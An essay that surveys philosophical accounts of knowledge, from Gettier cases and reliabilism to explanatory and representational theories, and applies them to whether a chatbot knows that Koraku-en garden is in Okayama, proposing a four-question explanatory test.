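# What it takes for an AI system to know that something is so

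## What it is to know that something is so

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has mostly asked what it takes for a person to know something. Now that chatbots answer factual questions in ordinary language, philosophers and computer scientists ask the same about AI systems. For example, if someone asks a chatbot where the Koraku-en garden is, and it answers that the garden is in Okayama, Japan, does the chatbot know that?

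The answer is right. The garden lies behind Okayama Castle, according to *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden* by MLIT, Japan's ministry of land, transport and tourism. Language models can produce this answer without looking anything up. LLMpedia's *Koraku-en*, which a language model wrote without access to outside sources for an experimental encyclopedia, also puts the garden in Okayama.

To say that the chatbot "knows" could mean three things. The weakest is that it answers correctly. People do use the word this loosely. In John Hawthorne's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want the number who would answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Much research on language models has used a similar standard. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and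 colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a 2019 paper by Petroni and others, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". This is a weak test, because a model may fill the blank with "Berlin" and then answer "Hamburg" when the wording changes.

The claim could also be that people can recover the information from the system. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, warn against inferring from this that the system itself has knowledge. People may learn about the world from a model because it contains information, as a dictionary does, even if none of its internal states is a state of knowledge. Or the claim could be the stronger one, that the chatbot itself knows where the garden is, as a resident of Okayama does. Neither correct answers nor recoverable information settles whether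 a system knows something, because an answer can be right by fluke, and a system can contain the information and still answer "Kyoto".

This report is about propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. It includes knowing where the garden is, because that means knowing the proposition that answers the question "where?". Knowing how to do something, such as play the piano or make a pie, seems different. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge and that people can exercise it without drawing on any knowledge that something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, this has been the received view, though it has opponents. A chatbot that writes a graceful paragraph about Japanese gardens has an ability of some sort, but that doesn't settle whether it knows that this garden is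 in Okayama.

### Truth, belief and justification

The usual starting point is that a person knows a proposition p if and only if three conditions hold: p is true, the person believes p, and the person is justified in believing p.

Truth is the least controversial condition. Nobody can know that Koraku-en is in Kyoto, because it isn't, and a chatbot that confidently gives that answer does not know it either. Sports fans whose team has just won sometimes say they "knew" it would lose, but most epistemologists treat such talk as exaggeration. Truth here depends on how things are, not on what anyone can show, so it is either true or false that a coin landed heads even if nobody checks.

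Belief, in the sense that matters here, is more than thinking something probable. It is closer to having settled the question. A tourist who ticks "Okayama" on a quiz sheet with a shrug has given the right answer without believing it. What would count as belief in a language model is much less clear. Fierro and colleagues begin with high confidence: the model has to favour "Okayama" clearly over the other places it could have named. They then define a stronger version, adapted from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, on which the model must also believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that conflicts with it. A chatbot that puts the garden in Okayama in one answer and outside Japan in the next would fail. (So would every human being, strictly speaking, since nobody believes all the consequences of what they believe. The stronger version is best read as an ideal that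 a believer can approach.)

Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Albert, who takes a quiz on English history convinced that he is guessing. Albert correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gets most of the other questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, which he must once have learned, but does not believe it. Critics reply either that Albert tacitly believes it or that someone so unsure doesn't know it. Radford's argument rests on the run of correct answers, which a chatbot can also produce whether or not it has beliefs.

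The third condition, justification, is whatever makes a true belief well founded rather than a lucky guess. Suppose a tourist flips a coin between Okayama and Kyoto and then firmly believes the result. If the coin lands on Okayama, the belief is true, but the tourist has not found out where the garden is. Justification does not require that the believer has ever argued for the belief. Most people have never defended the claim that five plus five is ten and would not know how to start, yet they know it. Having good evidence available is also not enough, because the belief must be based on it. A tourist who has an accurate guidebook in her bag but settles on Okayama because of a horoscope has excellent evidence available, but she does not base her belief on it.

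### Justified, true and still lucky

Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) shows that the three conditions are not enough. In its first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief is therefore true. Gettier assumes at the outset that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion, so Smith's belief is also justified. Yet Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because he based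 this belief on the coins in Jones's pocket, and it is true because of the coins in his own.

Philosophers now call any example of this kind a Gettier case. The belief is justified but true by luck, so it seems not to be knowledge. For example, suppose the editor of an otherwise careful guidebook confuses Koraku-en with a different garden, wrongly thinks that the other garden is in Okayama, and so prints "Okayama" under Koraku-en. A reader who trusts the book has a true belief and a good reason for it, but the reason has nothing to do with why the belief is true.

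Requiring that the believer not reason from anything false would rule out Smith's case, since he relied on Jones's getting the job, but it would not rule out others. In a case Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look like real barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn there and believes that it is a barn. He has inferred nothing from a falsehood, and the barn itself causes his belief, but his being right seems too much a matter of luck to count as knowledge. No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance since, and some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, have given up trying to analyse it. Most philosophers still hold that truth, belief and justification are each necessary.

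### Reliability or reasons

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a belief justified. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, compared ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with ways they regard as good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning. The bad ways produce many false beliefs while the good ways produce mostly true ones, and he proposed that this alone makes them bad or good. On this view, later called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs.

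Justification then comes in degrees, as it should. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified than one who glimpses it across a valley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), well over half of the beliefs a process produces must be true, but reliabilists leave the exact figure vague. Reasoning and memory need a separate condition, because even flawless reasoning from false premises may produce false beliefs. Goldman requires only that they mostly produce true beliefs when they start from true ones, and that the starting beliefs also be justified.

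A reliabilist does not require the believer to be able to say why the belief is justified. Someone who learned where Koraku-en is from a good teacher, and has long since forgotten the lesson, may still be justified in believing it is there. This makes the view easy to extend to animals and perhaps to machines. It also raises the problem of how broadly to describe the process that produces a belief, which Goldman saw from the start and did not solve. The process behind the chatbot's answer can be described as answering questions, answering questions about Japanese geography, or answering questions about Koraku-en. The chatbot's error rate may differ for each of these, in which case the same answer is justified under one description and unjustified under another.

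On the rival view, knowledge requires reasons that the knower can reflect on. The best-known argument for it is a story from Laurence BonJour (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance. Simple reliabilism implies that it is justified. BonJour thought it clearly wasn't, because Norman has no reason, from his own point of view, to hold it. Feldman and Conee (1985) argue more generally in *Evidentialism* that whether a belief is justified depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. To apply this to the chatbot, we would ask whether it has anything that supports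 "Okayama". Its record on other questions would matter only as far as it had access to that record.

In defense of reliabilism, Goldman later suggested that people judge Norman harshly because his power resembles ones they already distrust, such as extrasensory perception. Other reliabilists point to chicken-sexers, who accurately sort male from female chicks but cannot say how they do it. Some philosophers grant that chicken-sexers know, even if their beliefs are not rational. Mixed positions require a reliable process but also require something of the believer.

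### Representation and the possibility of error

Belief in the ordinary sense requires representation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something being so and can therefore be correct or incorrect. It is a misrepresentation when its content does not match how things are.

Part of what makes a state a representation is that it can be wrong. Suppose some internal state of the chatbot occurs whenever it processes text about a garden in Okayama, and occasionally when the text is about a garden in Kyoto. If the state stood for whatever triggered it, it would stand for "a garden in Okayama or Kyoto" and would never be wrong. But a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent the world as one way rather than another, and its being right is no achievement. To count the Kyoto occurrences as mistakes, a theory has to determine what the state stands for using something more than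 its triggers, perhaps what training selected it to do or how the rest of the system uses it.

Not every representation is a belief, either. Hofweber and colleagues compare believing with imagining. A person who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the parts after it. The weights start out more or less random. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. If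 many sentences in the text place Koraku-en in Okayama, the model comes to assign a higher probability to "Okayama" after words like "Koraku-en is a garden in", without anyone entering the fact by hand.

Developers then adjust the weights further in a stage called fine-tuning. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers change the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The raters may reward an answer for being helpful or concise as well as true.

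When a user asks about the garden, the weights normally don't change. The program converts the question into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input, unlike the weights. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many chatbots first write out intermediate steps, or search the web and add what they find to the text, but the model continues that longer text in the same way. Without a search, any information the chatbot has about Koraku-en must be in its weights and in the activations that the weights and the question produce together.

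Hofweber and colleagues think that this history determines whether a model can have beliefs. Pre-training gives the internal states only one function, helping to predict text. A state that represented the garden as in the wrong city would serve that function if it improved the predictions, whereas a false belief is defective just because it is false. So a model that has only been pre-trained may have representations but no beliefs. They argue that fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can make representing the truth part of the states' function. This may work only to a limited extent in practice, since human raters can only reward what seems true to them.

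There are three main families of views on whether the chatbot knows where Koraku-en is. Explanatory accounts identify knowledge by its role in explaining why an agent's actions succeed, so the chatbot knows only if a true and well-founded representation of the garden's location explains its success. On the second family of views, the chatbot knows if it behaves reliably, or if its behaviour makes good sense once people credit it with knowledge. On the third, language models are tools that know nothing themselves, though people can use them to learn where the garden is.

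## Knowledge as the state that explains successful action

The idea that knowledge is connected to successful action is very old, and so is the main difficulty with it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines two guides on the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece. One knows the way, while the other has never been there and doesn't know it, but has a true opinion about which road to take. Both will get their companions to Larissa, so true opinion seems to guide action as well as knowledge does, and it is hard to see what knowledge adds.

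Meno suggests that the man who knows will always find the right road, while the man with true opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that anyone with a true opinion will go the right way for as long as he has it, but he may not have it for long. He compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which walked off unless someone tied them down. He says that a person ties down a true opinion by "causal reasoning", roughly working out why the thing is so, and that this turns the opinion into knowledge.

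The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives an example of the difference this could make. Suppose the road to Larissa seems at first to be heading in the wrong direction. A traveller who knows the way is less likely to be put off, while one who merely has a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back. On an easy road the two would do equally well, and Socrates says as much. He even suggests that successful statesmen such as Themistocles governed by good opinion and had no more knowledge than soothsayers, who say many true things without knowing anything about what they say. (Critics of language models make much the same complaint.)

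Linda Zagzebski's version of the puzzle is aimed at reliabilism. She asks why a true belief should be better for having come from a reliable process, when a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a reliable process may bring practical benefits beyond the truth of this one belief. Explanatory accounts of knowledge can be read as attempts to identify such benefits.

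### The burglar and the diamond

Timothy Williamson gave the best-known modern argument that knowledge explains action better than true belief does. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, even though the risk of discovery grows the longer he stays (*Knowledge and Its Limits*, 2000; quoted in full in Logins, *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, 2021). Williamson's explanation is that the burglar knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he truly believed it would explain his persistence less well. He might have believed it because someone had told him there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would still be true, but he would look under the bed, find nothing, and very likely leave.

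Suppose every burglar looks under the bed first and finds nothing. Suppose also that a burglar who still believes there is a diamond in the house stays all night with probability 0.9, and one who has given up the belief goes home.

- If he knew when he came in, say because he had watched the owner carry the diamond indoors, the chance that he still believes after looking under the bed is 0.95. The probability that he stays is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.
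- If he believed only because of the story about the bed, the chance that he still believes is 0.1, and the probability that he stays is 0.09.

Some true beliefs that fall short of knowledge last longer. If half the burglars who believe truly without knowing rely on the story about the bed, and the other half are as persistent as the one who knows, the group's average is about 0.47. Williamson claims only that, in suitable circumstances, this average will be lower than the figure for knowledge.

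He makes the same point about a visitor who is about to knock on your door when you would rather not answer. To predict whether the visitor will take offence, you ask whether he knows that you are in. If he does, your silence probably won't change his mind, and he will be annoyed. If he has only a true belief that you are in, he is more likely to conclude that he was wrong and leave without resentment.

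Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, agree that there can be such a gap. A visitor who still believes that you are in after you have failed to answer is just as likely to take offence whether or not he knew it when he arrived. Knowledge only makes the belief more likely to last that long, because some true beliefs rest on a bad inference that the visitor will notice once he stops to think. They argue that we can therefore explain his annoyance just as well by saying that he had a true belief that would survive scrutiny.

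In the burglar example, a true belief that survives the look under the bed gives a probability of 0.9, slightly higher than the 0.86 for knowledge, because even someone who knows can lose the belief. Magnus and Cohen see that belief might have this advantage but don't insist on it, because Williamson could switch to knowledge that will survive scrutiny, which would make the probabilities equal. Their argument needs only a tie, because if belief of the right sort always does as well as knowledge, psychologists have no need to add knowledge to their list of explanatory states.

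Williamson has a general reply to proposals like this. If a substitute for knowledge is not strictly equivalent to it, there will be possible cases in which a person has one and lacks the other, and in some of these, he says, the difference will affect what the person does. For example, suppose the substitute is true belief that relies on nothing false. The burglar could have such a belief and still come across misleading evidence during his search, which may persuade him to leave. Requiring the belief to be stubborn in the face of such evidence would exclude some people who know, since people can know things without being stubborn about them. Logins uses this reply against Magnus and Cohen. If "will survive scrutiny" just means that the belief is stubborn, many people who know something don't have such a belief. If it means that the belief is so well connected to the truth that no future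 inquiry would overturn it, it sounds the same as knowledge.

Williamson also asked what it was about the burglar when he entered that led to the long search, whereas the survival of his belief comes later. Logins raises this objection against Jens Kipper, who proposed explaining the search by a belief that the burglar keeps all night. A state that accompanies an action can correlate with it almost perfectly without causing it. For example, Logins may be digesting throughout his afternoon walk around the office, but his digestion doesn't make him walk. Magnus and Cohen anticipated a version of this objection. They reply that whatever will make the belief last is already there when the person arrives, and that a theory of why beliefs persist could explain what it is. This seems right, though they don't supply that theory.

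The recipe has its own weak point. McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, objects that Williamson simply assumes that a difference between knowledge and its substitute will show up in behaviour somewhere. Williamson also holds that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Suppose the burglar has a confident true belief based on nothing false, but the owner very nearly took the diamond to the bank that afternoon. If so, his belief is not safe, and by Williamson's standard he doesn't know. But the house and the burglar's state of mind may be just as they would have been if the owner had never thought of the bank, so why would he leave any earlier? (Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, whose similar case McGlynn cites, think that the person in such a case does know, and that it is the safety requirement that has to go.)

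Williamson's critics seem to have the stronger case that explanations of action need not mention knowledge as such. But they concede most of what matters for judging an AI system. How well a belief is founded affects whether it survives apparent counterevidence, and therefore what the believer does next.

### Explaining an action and explaining its success

Bernard Molyneux, whose objection Logins also discusses, imagines that someone removes the diamond shortly before the burglar arrives. The burglar can't know that there is a diamond in the house, because there isn't one. He still searches all night for the same reasons as before. The truth of his belief therefore seems irrelevant to explaining his search, even when the diamond is there.

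Magnus and Cohen set out the usual argument that the truth of a belief can't be part of what causes behaviour. Causes have to act where their effects begin, so the causes of behaviour are in the head, but whether a belief about a diamond is true depends on where the diamond is. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, replies that people usually want more explained than a bare movement of the body. They ask why Napoleon invaded Russia, or why a woman flipped a wasp out of the window, and good explanations can mention Russia and the wasp too. Logins replies to Molyneux that knowledge can explain some all-night searches without explaining every one.

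A simpler answer is that the two searches end differently. The burglar in the house with the diamond can find it, and the other can't, however long he stays. His belief, true or false, may be enough to explain why he searched, but an explanation of why he succeeded must also include that the belief was true. This doesn't yet give a reason to prefer knowledge to true belief, because a burglar who has been told a false story about the bed might open the drawer on his way out and find the diamond anyway.

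### Four accounts of what knowledge does

In *A State of Mind* (2000), Williamson treats knowing as a mental state in its own right, which can't be broken down into belief, truth and some further ingredient. Believing truly that it is raining, in contrast, combines a mental state with a fact about the weather. Williamson does not define knowledge by its role in action. Other philosophers start from a role that knowledge, or the concept of knowledge, plays and infer what knowledge must be like.

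Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), asks why people would have the concept of knowledge. He imagines a small community with only basic needs. Its members need true beliefs about things they can't check for themselves, so they have to work out whom to ask. For example, someone on the ground may need to ask someone up a tree whether a tiger is coming. A good informant is likely to be right about the question, available to answer it, and recognisable as likely to be right. Craig thinks the concept of knowledge developed from picking out good informants. People then came to use it more broadly, so that a hermit whom nobody would think of asking can still know things. Williamson makes a related point about two people who face each other and can each see what is behind the other's back, so it matters to each of them whether the other knows.

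On Craig's account, knowledge explains the success of the person who asks. Reliably telling people something is not enough for a chatbot to know it, because Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. The rings in a tree stump reveal the tree's age, but nobody thinks of the stump as an informant. An informant takes part in the exchange, and can see what the inquirer is after and help accordingly. A chatbot, unlike a railway timetable, at least appears to do something like this, but Craig's account alone doesn't settle how much of it a chatbot must really do, rather than appear to do, to count as an informant.

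Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers should study knowledge itself and focus less on the concept of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he argues that knowledge is a natural kind, a category that science discovers in the world, like gold or water. He finds it in the work of biologists who study animal minds. The piping plover, a small shorebird, drags its wing as if it were broken to lead a predator away from the nest. Kornblith grants that the bird's beliefs and desires are enough to explain any single performance. In his view, biologists need knowledge to explain why plovers have the perceptual and cognitive equipment that produces such beliefs. Plovers have it because it reliably produced true beliefs, which helped earlier plovers feed themselves and protect their young. On this account, knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, and that reliability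 explains the population's success over time.

This largely avoids the argument about the burglar, since Kornblith never needed knowledge to explain a single action. It is harder to say how his account would apply to an AI system. For a language model, the closest thing to natural selection is training, which selects for true beliefs only to the extent that the outputs it favours are true.

John Hyman rejects the idea that knowledge is a kind of belief. *The road to Larissa* (Hyman 2010) argues that nobody can solve the puzzle in the *Meno* while holding on to that idea. On his theory, first set out in the 1990s, to know a fact is to be able to be guided by it, so that the fact can be one's reason for doing or thinking something. A traveller who knows the way can take the road because it leads to Larissa, whereas one with a true opinion takes it because he thinks it does, and would have taken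 it even if he had been wrong. *Knowledge and evidence* (Hyman 2006) claims that this theory has considerably more explanatory power than Williamson's.

This definition is an attractive answer to Plato because it includes the fact itself in the explanation of the journey. But it has to explain how being guided by a fact differs from being guided by a belief that happens to match it. If the only difference is that one has to know the fact, the definition may be true but won't help us decide whether a chatbot qualifies. It needs to explain, without appealing to knowledge, how facts affect what a system does.

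John Greco holds that knowledge is a success that comes from ability. If a gust of wind blows a bad archer's arrow into the bull's-eye, her skill doesn't explain the hit. Similarly, someone knows something only if they believe the truth because of their own intellectual abilities, such as good eyesight or sound reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greco counts only stable features of a person's cognitive character as abilities, which rules out reliable but fleeting quirks. He also thinks that the person deserves credit for the true belief, and that this makes knowledge better than a lucky true belief. The success is in believing correctly, so it comes before anyone acts on the belief.

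Jennifer Lackey objected that people don't deserve credit for everything they know. Suppose a visitor to Chicago gets accurate directions to the Sears Tower from the first passer-by he asks. He seems to know where the tower is, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit for his being right. Greco answers that credit can be shared, as when a footballer scores easily from a teammate's brilliant pass and still gets some credit for the goal. The same question arises on a much larger scale for language models, because almost everything they could know about things like the tower's location comes from what people wrote.

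### Representing a fact and using the representation

None of these four accounts goes into much detail about what has to happen inside the knower. Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How* (2024), do. They hold that knowing that p is a kind of know-how, together with its exercise. An agent who knows that p knows how to

1. represent that p,
2. ground the representation in the fact that p,
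3. use the representation to guide action with respect to p when needed, and
4. store traces of such representations.

The agent also has to have exercised this know-how. Otherwise people could know things that aren't so. While your dog is out in the garden, you may still be able to represent that it is in front of you. You don't know that it is, because there is no such fact to ground the representation. You only have the ability to gain that knowledge if the dog comes in.

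The know-how can go unused for long periods. Someone who isn't thinking about the dog doesn't need to represent it, as long as a trace remains that can bring the representation back. Piccinini and Hetherington say that this trace might be a configuration of connection weights in a neural network, which need not represent anything explicitly. The action need not happen either, and it may be purely internal. They mention patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state who could not express what they knew through ordinary behaviour but managed to communicate through internal acts.

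On this account, representation requires a system of internal states that has the function of doing several things together. The states must correspond in structure to what they represent and carry information about it, in the sense that a state makes it more probable that the thing is so. Signals from the thing must be able to activate them, but some of the states must also be able to occur in its absence, as they do in memory. The states must be able to guide action because they meet these other conditions. For example, each eye receives no light signals at the spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. The visual system represents what is probably in that part of the scene by extrapolating from what surrounds it, so it can be wrong.

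They also distinguish content that users assign from content that a system acquires by itself. A map represents a coastline because people made it and read it that way, whereas a brain state gets its content from evolution, or from the animal learning to track its surroundings and act on them, and needs no interpreter. They focus on brains and the simple empirical knowledge that most animals have, but in a note they cite evidence that networks trained only on text build internal models of what the text describes.

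They say very little about grounding beyond equating it with justification by the facts, and they make clear that they are not trying to explain how it works. This is a serious gap, since grounding is what is supposed to separate knowledge from a lucky match.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains how internal states contribute to a system's success, though its theory is about representation rather than knowledge. Shea starts with systems that robustly produce some outcome, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and whose history explains why they produce it, for example through natural selection or learning from feedback. Producing that outcome is then one of the system's tasks. Some of the system's internal states correlate with conditions in the world, or relate to one another in ways that mirror relations in the world. Roughly, a state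 represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains how the system manages its task.

When a rat has learned to find food in a maze, certain cells in its brain fire at particular places, and the rat can use them to work out a route. When these cells represent its position correctly, the rat reaches the food, and their correctness helps explain why. When the cells for one corner fire at another, the rat turns the wrong way, and the error explains the failure. Shea thinks the purpose of representations in cognitive science is to provide this kind of explanation, in which correct content explains success and incorrect content explains failure.

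This account also helps explain what the chatbot's state represents when it occurs for gardens in Okayama and occasionally for a garden in Kyoto. If the state's connection with gardens in Okayama explains the chatbot's success in directing people, then the state represents a garden as being in Okayama, and the Kyoto occurrences are mistakes. But this depends on the chatbot's task, so the doubt that Hofweber and colleagues raised about pre-training applies here too. If the task is only to predict text, the state might represent no more than what people tend to write about the garden.

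### The explanatory test

Parts of these accounts can be combined into a test with four questions. For a given system and a given proposition p:

1. Does the system represent that p?
2. Is p true?
3. Is the representation grounded, meaning that the fact that p accounts for it?
4. Does the system's use of the representation explain its success?

None of these philosophers has proposed this combination. The requirement of representation comes from Shea and from Piccinini and Hetherington. They all share the requirement of truth. Grounding comes from Piccinini and Hetherington, although Hyman's idea of being guided by a fact and Greco's requirement of ability are meant to exclude many of the same flukes. The link between use and success comes mainly from Shea, with support from Kornblith and from Williamson's burglar example. Craig adds a reason to care about the answers rather than a separate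 question, since people who depend on an informant want one whose answers are right for a good reason.

Several of them would object to the result. Williamson denies that knowledge is made up of simpler parts, so he could accept the test only as a guide to where knowledge is likely. Hyman would object to identifying knowledge with an inner representation. Piccinini and Hetherington require only that the representation be usable, which is a weaker condition than explaining an actual success.

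### Knowledge that nobody uses

The last of these differences matters because a system can have knowledge without acting on it. Alex Flint raised this problem in a sequence of essays in which he looked for a physical definition of the accumulation of knowledge that would distinguish a useful model of the world from a rock or a pile of recordings. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he considers the proposal that knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action.

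One of his examples is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first, it would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it gathers observations, it settles on one position, and by the time it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is there and fail otherwise. Flint finds this counterintuitive because knowledge seems to make an agent more flexible, but here the computer becomes more dependent on the world being a particular way.

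Flint turns this into a test using go-karts. A computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of a right-hand turn and plans its steering. If the turn were replaced with a left-hand one just as the go-kart entered it, the go-kart would take it badly, and worse than if it had been approaching a left turn from the start. The swap would make no difference to a cruder go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. He suggests measuring how much knowledge an agent has accumulated by how much worse it does after such a swap. This fits well with Shea's account, since the first go-kart fails after the swap because it represents a right turn that is no longer there.

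The test also handles a go-kart that steers by bumping into walls but records everything its sensors detect. Its hard drive contains more information about the track than the clever go-kart's model does. None of that information affects its driving, so the swap makes no difference to this go-kart either. By Flint's measure, it has accumulated no knowledge of the track.

Flint then gives a counterexample to his own proposal. A ship sails along a coast while its crew draw an accurate map, and it sinks before anyone has used the map or seen a copy. The map never guided any action. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge just because nobody used it.

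One reader replied that the same reasoning applies to the hard drive. Someone could recover it and work out the shape of the track, so either both contain knowledge or neither does, unless the difference is how much computation it takes to make the contents usable. Another reader suggested that knowledge is always accessible *to* some agent, who could consult the map and adjust what they do without looking at the coast.

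This seems to be the right direction, and it fits with what Piccinini and Hetherington say about action. The sailors knew the shape of the coast. They represented it, the coast accounted for their representation, and they could have used that representation to steer if the ship had stayed afloat. The map has content because people give it content, and it contains information that a sailor could use, but it has no actions of its own to guide. So the last question of the test has to cover possible use as well as actual use. A system passes that question if it can use the representation and if doing so would explain its success. Stored information that the system cannot use to guide what it does still fails.

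That revision requires evidence that a system could use a representation, which is harder to get than evidence that it did. With enough help, a system could also use almost any information it stores, so an account of AI knowledge would need to say what counts as help. Rewording the question is clearly fair, but further training might create an ability the system didn't have before.

### Lucky beliefs that lead to success

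Gettier cases also challenge the test, because people can succeed by acting on beliefs that are true by luck. Nautilus' *This Simple Philosophical Puzzle Shows How Difficult It Is to Know Something* retells a case from Scott Sturgeon in which you remember buying two bottles of Newcastle Brown ale and believe that there are two bottles in your kitchen. A burglar has drunk the ones you bought but replaced them, so your belief is true. Suppose you then invite a friend round because of this belief, and you each have a beer. Your true belief is a good explanation of why the evening went well.

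If the test had no question about grounding, you would count as knowing. With it, you don't. Normally, your buying the bottles accounts both for your belief and for the presence of bottles in your kitchen, and that connects the two. The burglar broke the connection when he drank them. The bottles you find are there because of what he did later, which has nothing to do with why you believe in them. (As this shows, "the fact accounts for the representation" can't always mean that the fact directly caused it. Otherwise nobody could know that the sun will rise tomorrow.)

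According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Kaplan argued that whatever must be added to justified true belief to rule out Gettier cases doesn't improve anyone's intellectual position. That is hard to deny for this one evening, when nothing of practical value seems to be missing. The lack of grounding would matter if you had reason to check. If you had marked the original bottles and found no mark on these, you might wonder whether they were yours at all. The burglar who has a false belief about the bed is in a similar position, except that he finds evidence that undermines his belief almost at once.

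The case of Henry and the barn façades is harder. Suppose it starts to rain and Henry runs for shelter to the one real barn in the county. He represents it as a barn, it is a barn, its being there accounts for his belief, and he stays dry because he was right. The answer to all four questions is yes, though many philosophers would say that he doesn't know it is a barn. One could tighten the grounding requirement so that Henry must also be able to tell barns from façades by sight where he is. Piccinini and Hetherington prefer not to add a condition against luck, and note that philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge excludes it.

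An explanatory account gives some reason to agree with them. The façades down the road make no difference to what happens when Henry shelters in this barn, just as the trip the owner nearly made to the bank makes no difference to McGlynn's burglar. The façades would matter if Henry kept relying on his eyes for the rest of the afternoon. So whether he passes depends partly on whether the success to be explained is staying dry in this barn on one afternoon or a general ability to find shelter in that county. Anyone who applies the test should say which they mean.

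### Booking a train to the garden

Now suppose the chatbot can book tickets. A user in Osaka asks it for a train to the garden Koraku-en, it books a seat to Okayama, and the user gets to the garden. Does the chatbot know that the garden is in Okayama?

The garden is in Okayama, but it is less obvious whether the chatbot represents this. It might only have matched the garden's name to a place name that often appears near it. A system that relied only on names could have sent the user to Korakuen Station, which is in Tokyo. To represent that the garden is in Okayama, the chatbot needs an internal state that stands for the garden being there, that could be mistaken, and that can guide what the chatbot does about trains.

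Whether the state is grounded depends on how the model acquired it. Ordinarily, people who had been to the garden wrote that it was in Okayama, others repeated it, and the model learned from their texts. The chatbot's answer then traces back, through many steps, to the garden's location, so if the garden had been in Kyoto, the chatbot would probably have answered "Kyoto". If the chatbot had instead picked up "Okayama" from the guidebook editor who was thinking of a different garden, its answer would not trace back to this garden's location, and the user would have caught the right train by luck.

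Finally, the state has to explain the booking. If the booking form still had "Okayama" in it from the user's last trip and the chatbot just pressed the button, it would have booked the right train whatever it represented about the garden. To rule this out, researchers could alter the state so that it placed the garden in Kyoto, and see whether the chatbot booked a train to Kyoto. If the answer to all four questions is yes, then on an explanatory account the chatbot knows where the garden is. The user gets the same ticket in every version, so researchers can't tell from the ticket alone which version is true.

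## The view that reliable or intelligible behaviour is enough

Most people who say that a chatbot knows things say so because it gives good answers to an enormous range of questions, and they have never looked inside one. They don't look inside one another's heads either. If good answers are reason enough to say that a neighbour knows where Koraku-en is, perhaps they are reason enough to say that a chatbot knows it too.

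### Knowledge as a set of abilities

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that language models have a kind of knowledge they call instrumental. A system has instrumental knowledge of a true proposition because of what it can do. For a language model, that mainly means performing a wide enough range of the tasks people set it in ordinary language, with enough success. Its answers have to be relevant and roughly true most of the time, though they don't have to be perfect.

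Text from the internet contains many examples of tasks. "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") usually comes before a summary, and a French sentence next to an English one is often its translation. A model that can identify the task in a passage will predict the next word better. Yildirim and Paul think that trained models infer the task from a prompt and use it to predict the next word. This is why they think instrumental knowledge goes beyond grammar and common word patterns.

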